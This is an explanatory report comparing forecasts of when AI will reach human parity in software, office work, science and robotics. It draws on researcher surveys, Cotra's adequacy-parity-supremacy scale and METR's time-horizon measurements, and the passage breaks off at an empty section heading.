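# When AI will match people in software engineering, office work, science and robotics: the estimates and their stated constraints

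## What matching people in a domain means

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do the work people do now. They come from surveys of researchers, mathematical models, prediction markets and company leaders, and often reach the public as a single year. This work spans several domains. Software engineering is writing, changing and maintaining programs. Knowledge work is most office work, such as preparing contracts, accounts and reports. Scientific discovery means finding out something nobody knew, usually by experiment, and physical robotics means machines that handle objects in homes and factories.

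AI's abilities are so uneven that software engineering, office work, science and robotics each need a separate estimate of when AI will match people. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member at the research group tried to hand over three pieces of their job to the AI agents of February 2026. One agent rebuilt the web page of a complex economic model with working buttons but wrong numbers. The agents did worse at copying a finished article into a newsletter editor, which takes a person two hours, and the one that got furthest made up the footnotes. The length of task that AI could manage was 40 to 100 times shorter for work done by looking at a screen and clicking than for software work.

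### A contract, a law firm and a court

"Matching people" can mean several things, even within one domain. One is task parity, which means that an AI's output on a defined task is as good as a competent professional's, as judged by someone qualified. For example, an AI has reached task parity in drafting a supply contract if a senior partner at a law firm, without knowing where the draft came from, rates it as highly as a competent associate's.

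The firm still needs its associates because they also find out what the client actually wants, notice that a clause conflicts with last year's deal, and persuade the other side. The firm reaches replacement parity when removing its associates from this work would hurt it no more than removing its AI. Even then, courts may require a licensed lawyer's signature and clients may want a person they can hold responsible, so actual deployment may come years after the firm could have managed without the associates.

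Task parity and replacement parity already differ in practice. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic tasks from many occupations, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. The staff member gave even odds that AI would manage the last of the three tasks by late 2028 or early 2029, but expected to keep the job for some years after that because other parts of the work would become the bottleneck. For example, if AI gets better at preparing podcast questions, the scarce skill becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

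*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. It is then deployed in widely used products and workflows, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Task parity and replacement parity both belong to the first stage. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that history is a weak guide to how long AI will take to get from the first stage to the third.

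The RAND review's chapter on methods discusses a large survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, as if it had asked about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The survey actually asked about a far more demanding standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defined as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Language models did the primary drafting of the review, and people directed, checked and revised it, but at least this error survived, so it is safer to take survey figures from the surveys themselves.

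### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Replacement parity is based on comparing the output a sector would lose if all its people stopped working (P) with the output it would lose if all its machines stopped (M). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI testing organisation METR, builds a scale from these two losses in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026).

In every major sector P has always been 100%. Farms have seed drills and combine harvesters, but the machines would sit idle with nobody to run them. Adequacy is the first point at which P falls below 100%, meaning that machines alone can produce something, even if slowly and badly. Parity is the first point at which M is larger than P, so removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy P turns negative, and output rises when the people leave. Chess has reached this stage. Someone who wanted to win the most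 games per dollar would leave out the human partner, who can draw against a computer only by deferring to another computer on every move.

P and M need not add up to 100%, because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. Farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without tractors and other equipment, and the equipment would yield nothing without farmers, so the two losses add up to more than 190%. In the same way, a company can depend heavily on AI and still collapse without its staff, so a large M is not evidence that parity is close.

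Parity is also a weaker condition than the word suggests. Cotra expects people to still be better at many important subtasks when a sector first reaches it. Her earlier definition of "full automation" of AI research was stricter, requiring that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She warns that when a forecast is only a few years out, changing the definition can double or triple the median. Adequacy may pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it. In April 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy and that unsupervised agents would get stuck within weeks, though she would not have been "totally shocked" to learn otherwise.

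Cotra applied the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research the same month, reports her median estimates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. His own medians were early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a broader milestone that includes winning wars as well as production.

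Those dates soon became outdated. By November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was discussing METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. She wrote that, taken naively, this pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) credited AI with raising the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. It came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. On Cotra's scale, that speed-up would make M at Anthropic roughly 41%, since 1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 0.41. M is probably somewhat higher, because faster research has also used up the easier discoveries. For parity, Anthropic would have to lose less than M by removing its researchers, but the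 speed-up figure doesn't determine that loss, P.

### Reading a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening, so someone with a median of 2031 thinks there is an even chance it will come later. The arrival window runs from the forecaster's 10% date to their 90% date. If the forecaster's probabilities are sound, about eight in ten milestones will arrive within their windows, one in ten will come earlier, and one in ten will come later or never.

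People who say "within ten years" can hold quite different beliefs about timing. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said that AI able to sustain itself without people was more likely than not within a decade. We can infer from this that her median is under ten years, but very little else. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave more of his distribution: less than 10% within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 or 20% chance of never. Because he gives "never" at least 10%, there is no year by which he would be more than 90% confident that such AI will exist.

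The most likely single year is a different statistic from the median. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters objected that newspapers had compared their old most likely year with the output of a newer model and reported the difference as a change of mind. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work moved from 2028 in April 2025, when the AI 2027 scenario came out, to December 2030 in January 2026.

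Subtracting one median date from another is also a misleading way to estimate the time between two milestones. Ryan Greenblatt's medians, for parity in AI research and for AI that dominates top experts, were about 3.5 years apart. But his median for the wait itself, if parity came before 2035, was only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and those chances add up to make the median for the later milestone later.

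### Where the dates come from

Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability at each. They then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year when the average crossed 50%, which for HLMI was 2047. Respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally.

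Trend extrapolation starts from a measurement, here METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The leading model's time horizon was about five hours when Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, made her January forecast for software. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take five doublings. That would happen in mid-2028 at two doublings a year, or in mid-2027 at the 3.5-month doubling time that Greenblatt saw in the 2025 data.

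Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test was running out of tasks hard enough to tell models apart. In November, Naam raised a deeper objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real, messy work than the benchmark trend implies. Extrapolating from test results can estimate when AI will succeed at that kind of test, but estimating when it will reach replacement parity takes a further argument.

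Forecasting models link computing power, researchers' labour and AI's own contribution to research, then run the equations forward under many assumptions. The results depend heavily on the choice of method. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The runs of their model that matched the reported speed-up gave a median date of February 2027. A simple extrapolation of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and an estimate based on staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

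Forecasters then adjust such results by judgment. In January, according to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model's date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers" than give up AI for coding. Lifland put expert-beating AI 1.5 years earlier than the model's date, because he thought the model left out ways in which AI would speed up hardware research and the wider economy.

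Executives usually give forecasts without a method or a probability distribution. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the claim more precisely before estimating its chance of coming true at around 6%. Company leaders see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, the firms making the boldest claims are often the ones investing most, so their spending is weak independent evidence for their dates.

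### What forecasters expect to cause delay

A constraint is anything a forecaster says will delay parity or the use of AI that has reached it. Most stated constraints are a lack of ability, data or permission, or slow feedback.

Poor judgment is an example of missing ability. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that his biggest obstacle in trying to automate small safety research projects was that the AI made somewhat bad choices or mistook weak results for good ones. Missing data matters most where nobody has recorded the work in a form that a machine can learn from, as with much physical skill. Ability and data can partly substitute for each other. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI produced by automated research to learn new skills, including controlling robots, from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need.

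An AI that can easily check its own output can write a set of tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas were around 20 times longer than on METR's test suite. When each check takes an expensive training run or weeks in a laboratory, even a very capable AI can only repeat this process slowly.

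These three delay parity itself. Lack of permission (because of licensing, liability rules or a client's refusal) mainly delays use, since an AI can be as good as a radiologist in a country that forbids it to read scans. But a ban can also delay parity by stopping developers from collecting the records they would need to improve the system.

Forecasts differ in how much of this they include. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Greenblatt counted ordinary regulation but mostly left out aggressive government action to slow AI down. The 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

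## Two timetables that date several domains at once

Two published timetables give dates for coding, office work, science and physical work. One comes from the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which has thousands of respondents and a documented method. The other is Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, an essay that Matthew Wesney self-published in February 2026 without survey respondents or a documented method. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The two timetables disagree about the order. Wesney expects robots to catch up last, whereas the surveyed researchers expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a famous mathematical problem.

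### Who answered and what they dated

Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied in October 2023. The journal version came out in October 2025, two years after the responses were collected.

The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions about AI would not affect whether they took part. Researchers in industry and people with more than 1,000 citations still replied less often than others. Few respondents specialized in forecasting AI, and only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore probably didn't drive the results, but most of the dates are quick guesses.

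Each person estimated when four tasks, chosen at random from 39, would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. This makes the forecasts easier to confirm than to refute, because an AI doing a task shows that it is feasible, but a task that nobody has chosen to automate may have been feasible for years.

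| Domain | What AI would have to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or earlier |
| Software | Find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source program | 2033 or earlier |
| Office and service work | Handle telephone banking as well as human staff | 2028 or earlier |
| Office and service work | Do the whole job of a retail salesperson | 2031–2035 |
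| Research | Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Research | Carry out a machine-learning study and write a high-quality paper | 2042 |
| Research | Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 |
| Research | Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 |
| Physical work | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2033 or earlier |
| Physical work | Do the whole job of a truck driver | about 2035 |
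| Physical work | Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Physical work | Do the whole job of a surgeon | after 2053 |

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues give an exact number of years only for the six tasks AI is expected to master last. Most of the other dates here are limits inferred from their ranking of the tasks and from comparisons with earlier rounds of the survey. The tasks include little office work. The closest are telephone banking, translation and school essays, and there are no dates for work on contracts, accounts or financial analysis.

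Respondents expected their own job, AI researcher, to become fully automatable very late, after that of surgeon. Even so, AI Impacts, which runs the survey, noted that the date for AI researchers was 25 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, more respondents chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers) than in science (77) or health care (56). They may know the hard parts of their own work better than the hard parts of an electrician's. Some may also have reasoned that AI capable of AI research would soon do everything else, so AI research would be among the last jobs left.

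The expected dates have moved in both directions. In the 2016 round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to drive trucks by 2027 and to write a bestselling book by 2049. By 2023, the date for driving trucks had moved later, to about 2035, and the date for writing a bestseller had moved earlier, to about 2030. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare across the two rounds, 15 had later dates in the second.

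### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey's best-known result is a 50% chance by 2047 of HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate random group of 774 people estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

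The two dates ought to be close together. HLMI covers every task, and finding out what a client wants is as much a task as drafting a contract. Machines that reached HLMI could do any job made up of such tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

Chance differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain a gap of 69 years, especially since the 2016 and 2022 rounds also produced gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to differences between the questions. Only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This seems too small a difference to explain the gap, since many respondents would have to expect a disruption that set science back for decades. The other group had just dated the automation of four particular jobs and tried to think of one that would resist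 it, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instruction to ignore it.

Another set of answers in the same survey weakly supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they entered it. Extending each answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to reach human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. The support is weak because areas of AI research such as speech recognition don't together cover all human work.

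### Asking for a year or for a probability

The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. People who named a year for HLMI put a 50% chance of it about twice as soon as people who gave probabilities for set years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which show the same effect without any fitted curve. People asked how long it would be until HLMI had a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years, while others asked for its probability within 20 years gave a median of only 30%.

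His example of the retail salesperson shows how large the effect can be. When asked for the year in which this job would have a 50% chance of being automatable, 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. When asked instead how likely the job was to be automatable by 2043, only about half gave a probability of 50% or more. Respondents may treat the years listed in the question as a clue to how long a wait is normal.

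The two effects compound, so depending on the wording, the median researcher in 2023 gave full human-level automation a 50% chance by 2043 or a 10% chance by 2073. People who cite the survey usually report only the earlier date, for tasks (HLMI). Adamczewski found seven citing articles that reported either result. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh also gave the date for full automation.

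To make this kind of selection harder, Adamczewski pooled the two questions and took the median respondent at each date. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents still ranged from 1% to 60%. Pooling gives a fairer headline figure, but the estimate is still unsound because the answers to the two questions are incompatible.

The survey is better evidence of how opinion changed, because each round asked nearly identical questions. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. In the 14 months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT came out, it moved by 13 years and the full-automation date moved by 48 years. The 2023 round drew on more conferences, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the other researchers.

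### What has happened since 2023

Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that she had run a fourth round of the survey in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". AI Impacts' blog still listed no results from it in May 2026. The 2023 dates are therefore still the ones in use, and they come from people who answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

AI has since done some of the forecast tasks. Language models could write short programs such as sorting routines by 2024 at the latest, though respondents in 2022 had expected this around 2027. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude patched bugs it had found in open-source libraries. This comes close to the survey's security task, which respondents had placed near the end of their ten-year list.

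In physical work, by contrast, household robots succeeded in only 12% of real household tasks, according to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*.

More recent expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had reached its eighth wave of questions by the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Sarma and colleagues report that the panel was deeply split in 2025 over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, with one quarter of the experts putting the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. These problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, which the 2023 survey gave as examples of long-unsolved problems. *Introducing LEAP* gives an average of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer,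 shrinks years of research to days and develops cancer cures by itself. A reader disputed that the answers mean this. Even if they do, the scenario comes true only when its slowest part does, so the figure can't show which domain the experts expect first.

### Wesney's table

Wesney puts the domains in order. He argues that AI will match people in one domain after another because domains differ in their data, how quickly work gets feedback and how much of the work is physical.

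| Domain | "Human-level parity" | Confidence | Stated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 2026–2028 | High | Integration reliability, security edge cases, long-context consistency |
| Knowledge work | 2028–2033 | Moderate-high | Regulatory acceptance, liability frameworks, specialised data |
| Scientific discovery | 2030–2038 | Moderate | Wet-lab feedback, taste in hypotheses, failed-experiment data |
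| Physical robotics | 2033–2045 | Low-moderate | Moravec's paradox, scarce data from physical bodies, hardware reliability |
| All labour | 2045–2116+ | Low / very uncertain | Social, institutional, regulatory and physical complexity |

Integration reliability means that new code keeps working inside a company's existing systems. Long-context consistency means that an AI keeps track of everything relevant throughout a long job. Wet labs handle physical samples such as cells and chemicals. Failed-experiment data are records, mostly unpublished, of experiments that didn't give the hoped-for result.

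The essay doesn't show how Wesney derived any of these ranges. He lists the surveys, forecasting platforms and models he combined for his broader milestones, such as AI that transforms the economy, but for the domains he gives only years and a label. A reader can't tell whether "High" means 60% or 95%, or whether "parity" means task parity or replacement parity.

He also moved the survey dates earlier to allow for past underestimates of AI progress, without saying by how much. Some evidence supports moving them earlier. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time, so later scores may be lower. But forecasters who predicted 2025's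 benchmark results were about right on average, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

His three scenarios don't fit together well either. Their probabilities are about 12% for 2026–27, 55% for 2029–35 and 33% for 2045 or later. These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for 2028 or for 2036 to 2044.

Wesney's argument relies heavily on the gap between 2047 and 2116. He says that the choice of definition alone produced it, and concludes that most disagreement about AGI dates is about definitions. But the two definitions describe almost the same event, which is why the gap puzzled the people who ran the survey. The gap is better evidence that researchers' long-range dates are unstable. The 2116 in his last row is the survey's median for full automation, so by the survey's numbers there is a 50% chance that full automation won't have happened by then.

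### The software score

Wesney's clearest factual error is about software, the domain in which he is most confident. SWE-bench tests whether an AI can fix real problems reported in open-source projects, and checks its repairs by running each project's own tests. Wesney puts the top systems at 30–40% in February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a version that people have screened for faulty problems. The AI Track reports from Stanford's 2026 index that performance on it rose in a year from about 60%, already well above Wesney's figure, to nearly 100%.

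Correcting the number moves his date forward and also raises doubts about the test. Wesney writes that going from 40% to 90% would be the change from hit-and-miss code generation to highly reliable agents. If he is right, most of that change had already happened when he published. But if AI still broke companies' systems despite its high scores, the test doesn't measure the constraints he names, and a rising score is poor evidence for his date of 2026–2028.

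One of his milestones has also come early, at least in part. He expected that in 2029 AI would complete day-long projects with little oversight. METR's 12-hour measurement came within weeks of the essay, but a person would still have to check the AI's work, since it fails half the time on tasks of that length.

### Moravec's paradox

Wesney's first constraint on robots is an old observation in AI research. Machines have mastered many things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, more easily than things people do without thinking, such as crossing a cluttered room or picking up a cup. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, when computers could play good draughts but no robot could see and move as well as a one-year-old. Others, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made similar points in the 1980s.

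Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, making them so efficient that people don't notice how much their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort, so it feels harder. How difficult a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is to automate. The researchers who predicted that AI would solve the Millennium problem later than it would wire a house may have been judging by how difficult the tasks feel to people.

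The paradox is vague as a constraint, though, because it doesn't identify what robots lack or how long it will take to supply. Skilled movement may need far more computation than reasoning does. Or robots may mainly lack recorded examples, since people have written down vast amounts of reasoning but hardly anyone records the forces in their fingers. Speech recognition is some evidence for the second explanation, because people understand speech effortlessly and machines learned to do it once they had enough recordings. If scarce data is the main problem, Wesney has counted one obstacle twice, because his table lists it separately.

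### Treating the constraints as hypotheses

The rest of Wesney's constraints are plausible, but his table isn't evidence for them. Each can be tested. If integration reliability holds software back, AI that passes isolated tests should still produce changes that experienced maintainers reject. Liability and regulation are forms of missing permission, so where they are the constraint, AI that is good enough should go unused under strict rules but be used under looser ones.

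If slow wet labs are the bottleneck in science, better ideas from AI would shorten a project very little until experiments speed up. If the bottleneck is a lack of data on failed experiments, adding records of failures should improve an AI's predictions more than adding the same number of successes. If robots mainly lack data, they should keep improving as companies record more examples of physical work. Unreliable hardware would be the more likely obstacle if their progress stalls despite the added data.

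## METR's comparison of progress across nine benchmarks

The time horizon puts different kinds of work on one scale, so it can show how far AI in one domain trails another and how fast each is improving. METR developed it for software tasks, and in July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied it to nine existing benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, computer use and self-driving. AI could manage far longer tasks in programming than in operating a computer with a mouse, but it was improving at similar rates in both. It was improving much more slowly in self-driving.

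### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long the AI spends on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of program from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

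Skilled contractors attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

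On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The curve reaches an 80% success rate, or odds of four to one, at tasks about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Epoch AI extended the same curve to 99% and found that an AI with a one-hour horizon would reach that success rate only on tasks shorter than a minute. This is a naive extrapolation, since METR has too few very short tasks to measure reliability that high.

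A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What the nine benchmarks showed

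METR worked from published scores and ran almost no new tests. For benchmarks with only an overall percentage score, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. The resulting estimate can be very inaccurate when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
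| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40–100 times shorter | About the same |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Separate method, based on driving failures | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

OSWorld tests whether an AI can do simple tasks on an ordinary desktop computer by looking at the screen. Its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests better tools might close much of the gap. But agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

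A horizon means little for questions about videos, because a video's length barely predicts how hard the questions are. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short clip. Price was no better a measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where a job's pay had no significant relation to the success of OpenAI's o1.

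The time horizon can therefore be almost any length, depending on the domain chosen. For example, Epoch AI cites a speculative calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days.

### Turning a gap into a delay

If one domain's horizon is g times shorter than another's and doubles every d months, it will reach the other's *present* level after log₂(g) × d months. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At four months each, that takes just under two years, which is how far METR estimated computer use to be behind. At Tesla's 20 months per doubling, the same gap would take more than nine years to close. (The nine years isn't a forecast for Tesla's cars, whose gap may be larger or smaller than 50-fold.)

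The doubling time affects the delay much more than the size of the gap does. If computer use had been 100 times behind software instead of 50, the delay would have grown by only four months, but a doubling time twice as long would have doubled the whole delay. If both domains keep the same doubling time, computer use would stay 50 times behind software, and two years late, indefinitely. But if the lagging domain needs only short tasks, as much clerical work does, AI could match people in it while still far behind its level in software.

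The formula assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which isn't true even for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. The horizon for computer use was about two minutes in early 2025, so nearly four of its 5.6 doublings lay in this easier range. If computer use follows the same pattern as software, which nobody has shown, it should catch up sooner than the formula predicts.

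### Testing the prediction for computer use

If the horizon for computer use doubled every four months from two minutes in March 2025, it would reach about 13 minutes by February 2026 and 75 minutes by December. The agents failed at Epoch AI's two-hour newsletter job that February, which fits the projection. But one job is very weak evidence, and the failure would also fit much slower progress.

OSWorld is becoming a poor way to measure the time horizons of computer-use agents. In 2025, when the best system scored 42.5%, Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of the year. People score about 72% and take a median of 112 seconds per task. If every task had this median length, a score of 42.5% would mean a horizon of just under two minutes under METR's method, and 85% would mean about 19 minutes. A system would need about 96% to reach a horizon of 100 minutes, but 93% would be enough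 for 50 minutes. With scores this close together, a few faulty tasks could hide a doubling or create a false one, so computer-use agents need a benchmark with longer tasks.

For self-driving, the trend of 0.6 doublings a year predicts that performance would rise only about 1.8-fold between July 2025 and December 2026. A five-fold improvement would be good evidence that the growth rate estimated in 2025 was too low.

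### Software since the 2025 study

Kwa and colleagues' result, a doubling in time horizon every seven months since 2019, is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with more tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The new tasks explain some of the difference, because the old tasks had given 165 days for models since 2023. Fithian's easy stretch may explain some more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, so models crossed most of that stretch in under two years.

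In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Few tasks were still too hard for the best models, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, estimating the rest. With so little data on long tasks, small choices in the analysis had large effects. In March, for example, METR (2026) had corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

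METR's newest results, from 20 November, include much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Fithian's easy stretch can't explain this pace, because these models are far beyond the 30-minute mark. However, most of the human times are still estimates.

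Two more doublings from 40 hours would bring the horizon to about a month of full-time work by mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that it would reach this length between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks affects the level of the trend more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with several assumptions about these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast date by only four or five months. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, because the recorded times would then understate how much harder those tasks are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

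### How far off Cotra's forecast was

The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours, a little above the trend, in case progress had sped up. She soon judged that too low, which shows how getting the pace slightly wrong can affect a forecast.

By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

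The figure METR reported in November, about 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed the tasks and December's models may do better. Still, 24, 40 and 100 hours are closer than they look, because at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would go from 24 to 40 hours in under three months and from 40 to 100 in under five.

The assumed pace matters far more over a longer period. In five years, two doublings a year multiply the horizon by about 1,000, while a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 100,000. Forecasters who use this trend to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive therefore get dates that also depend on the pace they assume.

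Cotra also doubts that the scale means much beyond a few weeks. Several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, but they can divide up a month-long project, and they have to divide up one that takes years. If large projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it works for many projects, extrapolating the horizon to a year would give too late a date for automating them.

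### Benchmark hours and working hours

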